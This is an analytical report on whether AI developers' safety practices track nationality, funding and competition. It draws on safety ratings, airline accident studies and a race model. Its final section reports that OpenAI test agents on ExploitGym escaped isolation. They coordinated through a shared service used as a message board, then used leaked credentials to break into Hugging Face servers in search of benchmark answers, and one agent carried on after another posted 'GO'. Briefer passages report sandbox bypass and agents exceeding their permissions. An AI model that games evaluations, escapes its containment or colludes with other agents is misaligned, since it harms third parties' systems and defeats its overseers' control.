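Chinese institutions also publish results that reflect poorly on Chinese companies. In July 2025, the state-affiliated research institute CAICT released evaluations of 15 models from Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek. It rated nine medium risk and two high risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT defines risk differently from CAISI, so their results aren't directly comparable. But CAICT's results make it harder to dismiss CAISI's concerns about Chinese safeguards as mere rivalry.

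### Publishing the weights

Chinese developers usually publish the weights of their best models, but they can choose not to, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max. Publishing is therefore a safety decision as well as a business one, and it may be the most consequential decision these companies make.

One argument for publishing a model is that defenders can inspect it, adapt it and run it on their own computers. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, the AI model host Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers to investigate because the guardrails on American models blocked the work. A company could instead give trusted defenders special access to a private model, but Hugging Face needed help during an emergency and the open model was available.

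Openness also helps researchers, who can test a model directly, and businesses that want to keep control of their data. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* says DeepSeek's models appealed to users because they were free to use and adapt, cheap to run and good enough for many purposes. ChinaTalk credits openness with earning Chinese companies trust and global adoption, although it costs them revenue.

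The main argument against publishing a model's weights is that nobody can reverse it. Moonshot can't withdraw the copies of K3 that people have downloaded, even though researchers say the model bypassed a sandbox. Careful testing before release therefore matters more for an open-weight model than for a private one, yet the Chinese companies have published less evidence of such testing than the leading American ones have.

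There is no agreed standard for deciding when a model is too dangerous to publish. Özcan and colleagues want one because each developer now relies on its own judgement. The Chinese government may eventually impose different rules on models of different risk levels, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. Until then, delaying a release, as happened with GLM-5.3, gives defenders more time, and filtering training data may permanently reduce some of the danger.

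### Comparing China with other countries

Nationality explains only part of the difference in caution. In the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 scores, the five American companies scored about one point higher on average than the three Chinese ones, but the gap between Anthropic and xAI was twice as large. Z.ai and Alibaba both scored higher than xAI and France's Mistral.

Mistral's ranking is also a reason not to rely on strict national or regional laws. The European Union is a leader in AI safety regulation, but its best-known AI developer came last. The institute says Mistral's leaders consistently downplay frontier risks and sometimes dismiss them.

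The Chinese companies also differ from one another. Moonshot accepted weaker hacking performance and Z.ai delayed releasing its weights, while DeepSeek stayed out of the renewed industry commitments. In *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, Tse rejects the claim that China doesn't care about safety and says it is flawed logic to argue from that claim that America shouldn't care either. Tse runs Concordia AI, so he has a professional interest in cooperation between the two countries, but the work in Shanghai supports his view, at least about researchers.

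The clearest national difference is in testing for severe risks. All three Chinese companies failed the institute's risk assessment domain, while even xAI got a D−. However, Mistral, another open-weight developer, also failed. The developer most likely to enable misuse is one that releases a powerful open-weight model without testing what people could do with it after removing the safeguards. Most of the strongest open-weight models now come from China, so Chinese developers have the most opportunities to make that mistake.

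## Does having more money and computing power make a developer more careful?

Money can pay for tests, filters and safety researchers, and the two companies with the best safety ratings, Anthropic and OpenAI, are very well funded. But some companies with comparable resources have much worse ratings. xAI is the most extreme example, but Meta and Alibaba also score poorly, even though they could afford any precaution their rivals take.

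### Why money might matter

A well-funded developer can hire people to look for dangers and still have enough engineers to build the next model. If testers find a problem a week before launch, a company with a profitable parent can postpone it, while a start-up running out of cash may feel it has to go ahead.

Rich companies also have more to lose. If a start-up with $10 million in assets releases a model that causes $1 billion of damage, it goes bankrupt and never pays the other $990 million, so its owners have little financial reason to prevent the damage. A court could make a company worth $500 billion pay in full. The threat of paying damages is a weaker incentive for the worst disasters, because no company could pay for a pandemic. Regulators and journalists also tend to watch large companies more closely.

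A developer's money usually comes from investors who expect a return, and a company that has just spent billions on chips has a strong reason to start selling what the chips produce. Wealth also makes it easier to ignore critics. The Future of Life Institute mentions a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety, an amount Meta spent about every two days in 2025 on data centres and other capital projects.

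Whether a founder's control makes a company more careful depends on the founder. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so he could order an expensive delay that other shareholders would oppose, or refuse one they wanted.

### Resources beside safety scores

The table shows the nine companies' Summer 2026 safety scores with a rough measure of each one's resources.

| Company | Safety score | Measure of resources | Amount |
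|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Valuation, February 2026 | $380 billion |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Valuation, October 2025 | $500 billion |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Parent's capital spending, 2025 | $91 billion |
| Meta | 1.32 | Capital spending, 2025 | $72 billion |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | Valuation at stock market listing, January 2026 | $7 billion |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | Planned spending on cloud and AI over three years from 2025 | $53 billion |
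| xAI | 0.65 | Valuation when SpaceX bought it, February 2026 | $250 billion |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | Estimated compute used to train V4 Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Mistral | 0.33 | Valuation, September 2025 | $14 billion |

The five valuations are roughly comparable, although they come from different dates and valuations have changed quickly. Google's and Meta's capital spending can be compared with each other, but both companies also use their data centres for search, advertising or other businesses. Alibaba's figure is a plan that works out at about $18 billion a year. DeepSeek's figure can be compared only with other estimates of training compute, such as Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which is about 50 times higher.

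Richer companies tend to have higher safety scores. Google spends more than Meta, which spends more than Alibaba, and their safety scores are in the same order. Among the five companies with valuations, the rank correlation between value and safety is 0.6. Each of these patterns would arise by chance about one time in six.

The sizes of the gaps in safety scores are harder to explain by money. Anthropic's valuation was only one and a half times xAI's, but its safety score is two points higher. xAI was worth about 18 times as much as Mistral, but its score is only 0.3 points higher. Anthropic also leads on safety even though OpenAI had a higher valuation and Google DeepMind has a far larger parent company.

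The previous edition of the index gave low grades to a similar mix of companies. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, reported that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had earned some of the worst grades possible. These companies had very different amounts of money, so a lack of money can't be what they had in common.

### Meta

Meta was rich long before its safety rating improved. It spent $72.2 billion on capital projects in 2025 and ended the year sixth out of eight in the ratings. By summer 2026, it had risen to fourth out of nine and planned to spend up to $145 billion that year. The bigger budget may have helped, but the old one could easily have paid for everything Meta added. The leadership reshuffle that reviewers mentioned is a better explanation because it happened when the rating improved.

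In its new *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta promises to publish a description of how each frontier model should behave, including that it should accept being shut down and not seek power by coercion. Meta also promises to test whether its models follow that description and to release the results. It gave outside evaluators several versions of Muse Spark before release, and it pays people who report flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe.

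The reviewers praised Meta's framework for its analysis of how harm could occur, but found it inadequate on chemical and biological risks. They also criticized Meta for not disclosing its danger thresholds and for giving the board no power over deployment in the framework. Meta told the institute that it had substantially implemented the framework, but the institute can't verify such claims.

In September 2026, Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. This is better evidence of care than another written promise, since Meta had a reason to hurry while it was trying to catch up. But he cited the delay while suggesting that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, so it also served his argument. A company several points behind the leader also loses less by waiting than one in first place.

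Meta's treatment of dissent is the biggest reason to doubt that its culture has changed as much as its documents. The Future of Life Institute scored Meta's whistleblowing policy at 4.7 out of 10, not far below the top score, Anthropic's 5.7. But the reviewers said Meta had undermined the policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, signed one when she left, and Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars her from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company. She faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. An engineer worried about a model would have good reason to consider her case before speaking out, even though it isn't about AI catastrophe.

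Meta also spends little on some kinds of safety work that it could easily afford. The institute lists a Google DeepMind fund that gives outside safety researchers $5 million to $15 million a year, but it found no dedicated programme of this kind at Meta. Even $15 million would be about 0.02% of Meta's capital spending in 2025.

### Mistral

Mistral fits the idea that poorer developers are less careful. It has modest resources for this industry, and it received an F in five of the six domains and a D− in the sixth, information sharing.

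The best evidence that money mattered comes from the promises companies made in Seoul in 2024. Seven of the nine companies signed, and the five that have since published a safety framework are all much richer than the two that haven't, Mistral and Z.ai. A small company may have no staff to write a framework or run the tests it would require.

However, a basic framework costs little, and Mistral's leaders have publicly played down the risks that it would address. Extra money would not necessarily change their minds. When Z.ai listed its shares, it was valued at less than Mistral had been a few months earlier, yet it scored more than twice as high. Mistral's models are also the furthest from the frontier among the nine companies, so it has had less reason to prepare for dangerous capabilities. Its low score could reflect its attitude, its weaker models or its budget, and one company isn't enough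 to tell which.

### Evidence from airlines

Airlines offer better data, because there are many of them and they have had enough accidents to count. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. She asked whether an airline's operating margin, the share of its revenue left after operating costs, predicted its accidents in the following year. Her model was

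expected accidents = departures × e^(*bm* + other factors)

where *m* is the previous year's margin and *b* measures its effect. The other factors included flight length, experience, foreign routes and the year. Her basic estimate of *b* was −0.97, so an airline whose margin rose by 7.6 percentage points would have about 7% fewer accidents. At the average rate of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

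Good managers might make an airline both profitable and safe, which would produce the same pattern even if money had no effect on safety. Rose tested this by comparing each airline with its own long-run average. Airlines still tended to have more accidents after their own profits fell, and the estimated effect was larger and more precise than before. This is fairly good evidence that financial pressure itself affects safety.

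Profits mainly affected accidents at small and medium-sized airlines, and had no clear effect at the six largest. Rose suggests this may be because the largest airlines could borrow more easily or because regulators watched them more closely. Her estimates show no clear difference in accident rates between small, medium and large airlines when all have a profit margin of zero.

Rose also examined incidents, meaning hazardous events that did not result in an accident. For small airlines, each extra percentage point of profit margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents. For the largest airlines, higher profits were associated with more reported incidents. Rose warns that careful airlines may report more of their incidents, so a high count can reflect honesty. The same problem affects AI developers, since a company that discloses its models' failures can look worse than one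 that does not.

A later study by Madsen, a researcher at BYU, examined 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007 and found that they were safest when their finances were much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10% deviation from an airline's profit goal, in either direction, was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident. One possible reason is that managers close to a target are the most tempted to cut costs to reach it, though Madsen doubts they do this consciously.

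If AI developers behave like airlines, a developer might become less careful when its funding tightens, or when it is just short of a goal such as a fundraising target. This doesn't necessarily mean that rich developers are more careful than poor ones, because Rose's strongest results are about changes in one company's profits, and she found little difference between large and small companies.

The comparison with airlines has other limits. Passengers and insurers can punish an unsafe airline, and most victims of a crash are the airline's customers, whereas a misused AI model could kill people who have no connection to its developer. Airlines also follow detailed safety rules that regulators developed over decades of accidents, while AI developers still choose many of their own precautions.

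### Beliefs, ownership, staff and customers

Leaders' belief that AI is dangerous doesn't reliably predict how careful their companies are. Musk's warnings didn't make xAI careful. Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, and signing counts towards a company's rating. No corporate leader at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed, yet all three companies scored far higher than Z.ai. Disbelief may be a better predictor, since a company whose leaders dismiss the danger, as Mistral's do, has little reason to spend money on reducing it.

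Ownership matches the ratings better. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, which must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. At Anthropic, a trust whose five members have no financial stake can choose a growing share of the board, and eventually a majority. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI's business. xAI became a benefit corporation in April 2023 but gave up that status about a year later.

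This match is partly circular, because the index gives marks for such structures. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind stay in the same order when the letter grades are averaged without the governance domain, and OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind narrows only from 0.15 points to 0.12. Google DeepMind came third without any special structure, so a developer doesn't need one to rank near the top. Having one doesn't guarantee care either, since a large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders can change the trust's powers.

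Staff can push a company towards caution if they can safely object. The four companies with the best whistleblowing policies also have the highest overall scores, and none of the other five scored above 1 out of 10 for its policy. But the policy scores are based partly on survey answers, and Meta's record shows how far a company's practice can differ from its policy.

Customers are a weaker influence. They care about failures that affect them, such as leaked data, but have less reason to pay for protection against a pandemic. Some want fewer limits. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, and Anthropic refused over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance and lost the contract. The institute publishes its index partly because it thinks competition may reward profit over safety, and it hopes companies will try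 to protect their reputations when they are compared. That hasn't worked with xAI, whose score has fallen.

### Law

The law can affect both rich and poor companies, whatever their leaders believe. Axios interprets the summer index as a sign that voluntary safety commitments have begun to weaken before governments have created a lasting alternative. Several laws now cover part of the gap.

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, while New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. Both laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

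California and Illinois require developers to let employees raise safety concerns anonymously, and forbid them to retaliate against people who report serious dangers to the authorities. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring independent audits, which could provide the outside scrutiny that reviewers found missing even at the leading companies.

Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a code of practice. The code requires them to describe how they intend a model to behave, report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem. Signing the code is weak evidence of caution by itself, since Mistral signed all of it but ranked last, below Meta, which declined to sign and ranked fourth.

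Meta's whistleblowing plans suggest that binding law has more effect. The company is developing a way for employees to report any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk, wording nearly identical to that in California's law. OpenAI, by contrast, told the institute that it had no written policy requiring it to report serious incidents to any outside body. But a company like OpenAI must report the incidents that state law covers, whether or not it has its own policy.

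These laws mostly require companies to disclose what they do, and disclosure doesn't make a weak safeguard stronger. They also apply unevenly. California requires a published safety framework only from developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million. This may be one reason richer companies publish more about safety. These thresholds also leave out smaller developers, although Rose found that financial pressure affected safety most at smaller airlines and suggested that regulators could use this pattern to decide where to look.

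## Does a focus on safety cost a developer its place at the frontier?

Anthropic and OpenAI have the best safety ratings and have also set most of the capability records, even though safety work uses researchers, computing power and time that a developer could spend on making its models more capable. They have lost customers and some weeks in the rankings by holding back, but neither company has tried a long delay.

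### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how competition affects safety when several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the AI first. Its project succeeds with probability equal to its own *s* and otherwise ends in disaster, whatever precautions the other teams took.

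Suppose a careful team has a capability of 5 and a safety level of 0.8, so it scores 4.2. A careless rival with a capability of 4.4 and a safety level of 0.1 scores 4.3 and wins, with a 90% chance of disaster. The careful team could win by cutting its safety below 0.7, but its risk of disaster would rise from 20% to more than 30%. With a capability of 5.5, it would score 4.7 and win without cutting safety. No team can gain more than one point by abandoning safety, so a team whose capability lead is larger than that can be completely safe and still win.

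A team with a smaller lead can still maintain some safety, and how much depends on how strongly the teams mind losing to each other. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the follower must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower stops trying when losing is worth at least as much as winning, which is when *s* is at most Δ/*e*.

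In the example, Δ is 0.6. If each team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster (*e* = 1), the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.6 and runs a 40% risk of disaster. If *e* is 0.5, it can maintain complete safety.

The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated with the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues for teams whose capabilities fall at random between 0 and 3, with *e* set to 1.

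| What each team knows | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Only its own capability | 15% | 25% | 50% |
| Everyone's capability | 30% | 40% | 54% |

More competitors make the race more dangerous here, although they can make it safer when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Knowing rivals' capability also adds to the danger, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. AI developers can see one another's benchmark scores, so their situation is closer to the bottom row of the table than the top, though they know less about models that rivals keep internal.

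Some of the model's assumptions fit the AI industry poorly. In the model, the race ends when one developer wins, but first place on Epoch AI's index has typically changed hands every seven weeks. A developer that falls behind can take the lead later, so it has less reason to risk everything to be first, unless it expects one system to decide the race permanently.

The most important assumption is that safety always slows a team down at the same rate. One can relax it by changing the score to *c* − *ks*, where *k* is the capability lost per unit of safety. The careful team in the example then wins if *k* is below about 0.86. If safety work makes a model better, *k* is negative and the careful team pulls further ahead. The theory doesn't determine *k*, so it has to be estimated from what has happened to developers that held back.

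### Anthropic's delay and its growth

Dario Amodei and six senior colleagues resigned from OpenAI in late 2020 and founded Anthropic early the next year, according to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that they worried OpenAI was not on a path to develop AI safely.

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had just finished training the first version of Claude. Amodei decided to keep testing it instead of releasing it, because he feared setting off a race. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. NDTV reports that Amodei has since said the world probably gained "a few months" and Anthropic probably gave up the lead in consumer AI.

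The delay did not keep Anthropic away from the frontier for long. Claude 3 Opus set the company's first record on Epoch AI's index in early 2024, about a year after Claude's release. Anthropic had continued its research while holding back the product, so it mainly lost sales rather than technical progress. Lost sales can slow a developer later by leaving it less money for chips, but Anthropic could still pay for chips because it raised more than $7 billion from investors in its first few years.

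Business customers later brought in far more money. Anthropic's annualised revenue, which projects a recent month's sales over a full year, was about $1 billion in early 2025 and more than $47 billion in May 2026. The company's later accounts support the May figure. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* reports third-quarter 2026 revenue of $16.96 billion, up 47% from the second quarter, which puts second-quarter revenue at about $11.5 billion, an annual rate of $46 billion.

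Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and raised more than $107 billion, including private placements, at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion. It may also have overtaken OpenAI in revenue. Anthropic's third-quarter sales amount to $68 billion a year, while OpenAI told investors in October that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion, according to a source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. But Axios had reported in September that OpenAI's figure was near $70 billion, so the two companies may be about level.

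### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic also lost business when it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries. The dispute put a contract worth up to $200 million at risk, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

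Two courts have reached opposite results under different laws. In August, a federal judge in California found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. In September, an appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon, two to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the military needed. Under this ruling, military contractors can't use Claude in their Pentagon work, but other federal agencies can still buy it.

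Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed that request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects a rehearing because the court has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

The $200 million contract was small for Anthropic, which earned that much in about a day and a half at the revenue rate it reached in May. Losing military contractors as customers may cost much more, but investors did not seem to mind, since Anthropic's valuation roughly quadrupled between February and November.

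A smaller developer might be less willing to take the same risk. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a court filing in which 17 former officials argued that the designation could discourage AI companies from adopting safeguards at all. The race model leaves out this kind of penalty because it came from a powerful customer, not from slower research at Anthropic.

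### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's restraint in 2026 tests the model more directly, because it interrupted training. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Later that month, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, that prepares models for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

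OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, first to selected organisations. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI reserved the model's strongest cyber abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

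A longer interruption began in late September, after an agent got around its internet restrictions. OpenAI paused other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions.

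On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Had GPT-6.1 Astra come out in October, OpenAI's customers would have had a new flagship two and a half to seven weeks sooner. Seven weeks of progress at the frontier is too little to measure reliably on Epoch AI's index.

OpenAI lost rank in the meantime. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表* (2026) reports Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index scores of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 62 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 60 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The old GPT-6 Astra scored about 57. OpenAI was therefore behind both companies just before it released GPT-6.2 Astra and second afterwards. On Epoch AI's index, the release put it level with Anthropic.

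OpenAI's own comparisons are even more favorable to it. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new model scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. The comparison excludes nine tasks on which a substitute model replaced Fable 5.2.

It is hard to say how much of the lost ground was due to caution. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) argued in early September, before the longer pause began, that OpenAI's pace of releases had already fallen behind its rivals'. Meta also delayed a model that year for safety reasons, which may have reduced how far OpenAI fell behind by waiting. OpenAI paused because its agents had caused serious incidents. A company with better controls might not have needed to pause, so part of the delay was due to earlier carelessness.

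The pauses did not seem to frighten investors or customers. OpenAI told investors in October that its growth had accelerated after GPT-6 Astra came out. When the model was released, Semafor had described the company as "striving to regain the initiative" in the race.

The pauses also did not stop OpenAI from releasing more dangerous models. GPT-6.2 Astra is also at the critical level for cyber attacks, and it is OpenAI's first public model with a "high" rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters in response, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026).

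OpenAI has also reacted to competition as the race model predicts. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, temporarily paused less important projects and moved teams onto the company's main models. Storyboard18's *OpenAI fast-tracks GPT-5.2 launch after internal 'code red'* reports that GPT-5.2 followed in December. The article contains no evidence that OpenAI cut safety tests to save time, but it shows how strongly a rival's progress can affect a leading developer's schedule.

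### When safety helps

Some safety research improves a developer's products. In 2017, Amodei, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI on people's judgements of which of two behaviours is better. They hoped it would help make AI systems do what people want. OpenAI later used it to turn language models into assistants that follow instructions. This helped to make ChatGPT possible, so *k* in the race model was negative for that work.

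Anthropic is betting that the same is true more generally. Jack Clark told Perrigo that "we will show in business that a safer technology makes more money." The bet makes sense for some kinds of safety. A company that lets an AI agent edit its code has good reason to want an agent that won't cheat on the task or obey instructions hidden in a web page.

A reputation for caution also helped Anthropic get started, because people who worried about AI gave it part of the money and talent it needed to compete. Some of its first money came from Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, investors with ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members were among the first to take catastrophic AI risk seriously. The cryptocurrency company FTX, whose founder belonged to the same movement, invested $500 million. Soon after Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, seven more OpenAI employees joined them.

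None of this proves that customers pay for protection against catastrophe. Much of Anthropic's growth comes from Claude Code, its programming tool, and people may buy it because it writes good code. Other precautions make a product less useful to some buyers, as when Fable's filters pass a legitimate biology question to a weaker model. The disadvantage to the developer probably varies a great deal from one precaution to another. It may be smallest for improving reliability and largest for withholding a finished model, which is also the precaution that matters most if a developer can't make the model safe.

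### The developers missing from the rankings

Anthropic's success is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rankings include only developers that chose to compete. Suppose 20 groups of researchers worry about AI and consider starting a company. Fifteen decide that building frontier models would be too dangerous, while five go ahead and two of those reach the frontier. The rankings would show two safety-minded leaders but omit the 15 most cautious groups, so a reader might conclude that caution is no handicap.

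A well-funded company can also be missing from the rankings. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, planning to release no product until it had built a safe superintelligence. A developer that keeps to such a plan has no public model to score, so the rankings can't show whether it is far ahead or far behind.

The same selection effect applies to decisions within a company. Anthropic held Claude back for less than a year, and OpenAI's pauses lasted weeks. If either had waited two years, it might no longer be a leader, and nobody would cite it as evidence that careful companies stay at the frontier.

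Recent scores give a rough idea of how much ground a developer would lose in a longer pause. In June 2026, OpenAI's best model was just under seven points ahead of Meta's on Epoch AI's index, and the frontier gains about that much in six months. If OpenAI had stopped improving its models for six months while Meta kept up that pace, Meta would have drawn level, with xAI close behind. A leader can therefore take a few weeks to fix a problem and keep its place, but if it paused for six months, it could lose that place to developers with much worse safety ratings.

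### Did Anthropic speed up the race?

Anthropic's critics think its effect on competitors matters more than its own caution. Before Anthropic existed, Amodei helped lead the teams behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, and four of the company's seven founders worked on the 2020 paper on scaling laws, which showed that language models improve predictably with more data and computing power. By publishing these results, the critics say, people who worried about AI showed everyone else how to build it faster.

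A common defence is that somebody else would have done the same soon afterwards. The journalist Karen Hao disputes this because she found, in her reporting on OpenAI, that even Google did not commit money to scaling on the same terms until ChatGPT had shown that scaling could be profitable. However, her argument is about what the founders did at OpenAI, and ChatGPT had already set off the rush of investment by the time Anthropic released Claude.

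The critics also accuse Anthropic of going back on its word. Several people who spoke to its leaders in the early years came to believe that it would build frontier models for research but release only second-best ones. Anthropic gave this belief some support in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), where it said it had begun to offer Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. A year later, it released the most capable model in the world. One employee has replied that he never understood the strategy that way, and that the plan was always a looser one, to think carefully about each release. Anthropic seems never to have made a public promise as clear as the one its critics remember.

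Amodei's main reply is that nobody can learn how dangerous powerful systems are without building and studying them. He also hopes that rivals will copy Anthropic's precautions, which he calls a "race to the top". OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks after Anthropic did, which he can cite as an early success. But all three have since weakened their promises to pause, so competition can also erode precautions.

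The race model supports the critics on one point, since adding a third team raises the chance of disaster in the table from 30% to 40% when everyone's capability is known. But the model treats all teams as equally willing to cut corners, and it doesn't allow one team to change another's attitude, which is what Anthropic says it is trying to do. Without Anthropic, OpenAI would still have faced strong competition from Google, which provoked OpenAI's rush in December 2025.

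Anthropic's growth may help less careful developers more directly. It has agreed to pay xAI up to $120.5 billion for computing power over terms that run into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Anthropic, which has the best safety rating, will be a major source of income for xAI, which has a failing grade. However, xAI can't use the chips it rents out to train its own models.

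### Why ask everyone to slow down?

By 2026, Amodei thought the risks called for slower progress, but he did not offer to slow Anthropic alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposed outside evaluators working inside each company, an industry-wide agreement on the pace of development, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed unilaterally to the evaluators. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's share prospectus that Anthropic won't take the other steps unless the rest of the industry does too.

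The race model shows why a shared slowdown is easier to accept than a unilateral one. If both teams in the first example raise their safety by 0.2, their scores fall to 4.0 and 4.1. The careless team still wins, but the chance of disaster drops from 90% to 70%. If only the careful team raises its safety, it loses by a wider margin and the risk stays at 90%. Amodei told Perrigo that his 2022 decision was a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by not cooperating, but both would do better if they cooperated.

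Companies may also be tempted to cheat on an agreement, so each will be more willing to wait if evaluators it trusts can see that its rivals are waiting. Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right," but neither response bound anyone to a slower pace.

Companies that are behind may see an agreement to slow down differently from those in front. An equal slowdown suits the leader because it keeps everyone in the same order. Zuckerberg, whose company was several points behind, suggested that a general slowdown was unnecessary. Musk was also behind but took the opposite view, so a company's rank alone doesn't determine its view. Government could remove the choice by imposing one rule on every company, but Semafor described the first bill in Congress to pause AI development, introduced in September, as largely symbolic.

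The stock market listing may make it harder for Anthropic to act alone. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to build self-improving AI, with a warning that the business will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that the company is asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety. Special shares will largely keep the founders in control, so they could still order a long pause, but they would now have to explain it to shareholders who paid for growth.

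## Are the leading developers careful enough?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during testing. OpenAI and Anthropic have the best safety ratings in the industry, so these incidents are the most direct evidence on the objection's fourth premise, that the leaders are careful enough to prevent disaster. By then, all three leaders and Meta had also weakened their promises to stop if a model became too dangerous.

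Nobody had asked the models to attack outsiders. The filters that make Anthropic's and OpenAI's products hard to misuse didn't help, because developers often switch them off to measure what a model can do.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI tried to isolate several models from the internet and from one another while testing them on ExploitGym, which measures the ability to find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents turned a shared internal service into a message board, found a way onto the internet and pooled their discoveries. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this.

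The agents were trying to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board were among those 198. The agents used leaked login details to enter Hugging Face and look for answers. They ran code on 41 of its servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). None of this improved their scores. Most already had the answer they needed, but wrongly believed that OpenAI's scoring would also check how they had found it.

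Some agents recognised that they were going too far. One reasoned that it shouldn't harm real systems, then carried on after another agent posted "GO" on the message board. Others refused to take part.

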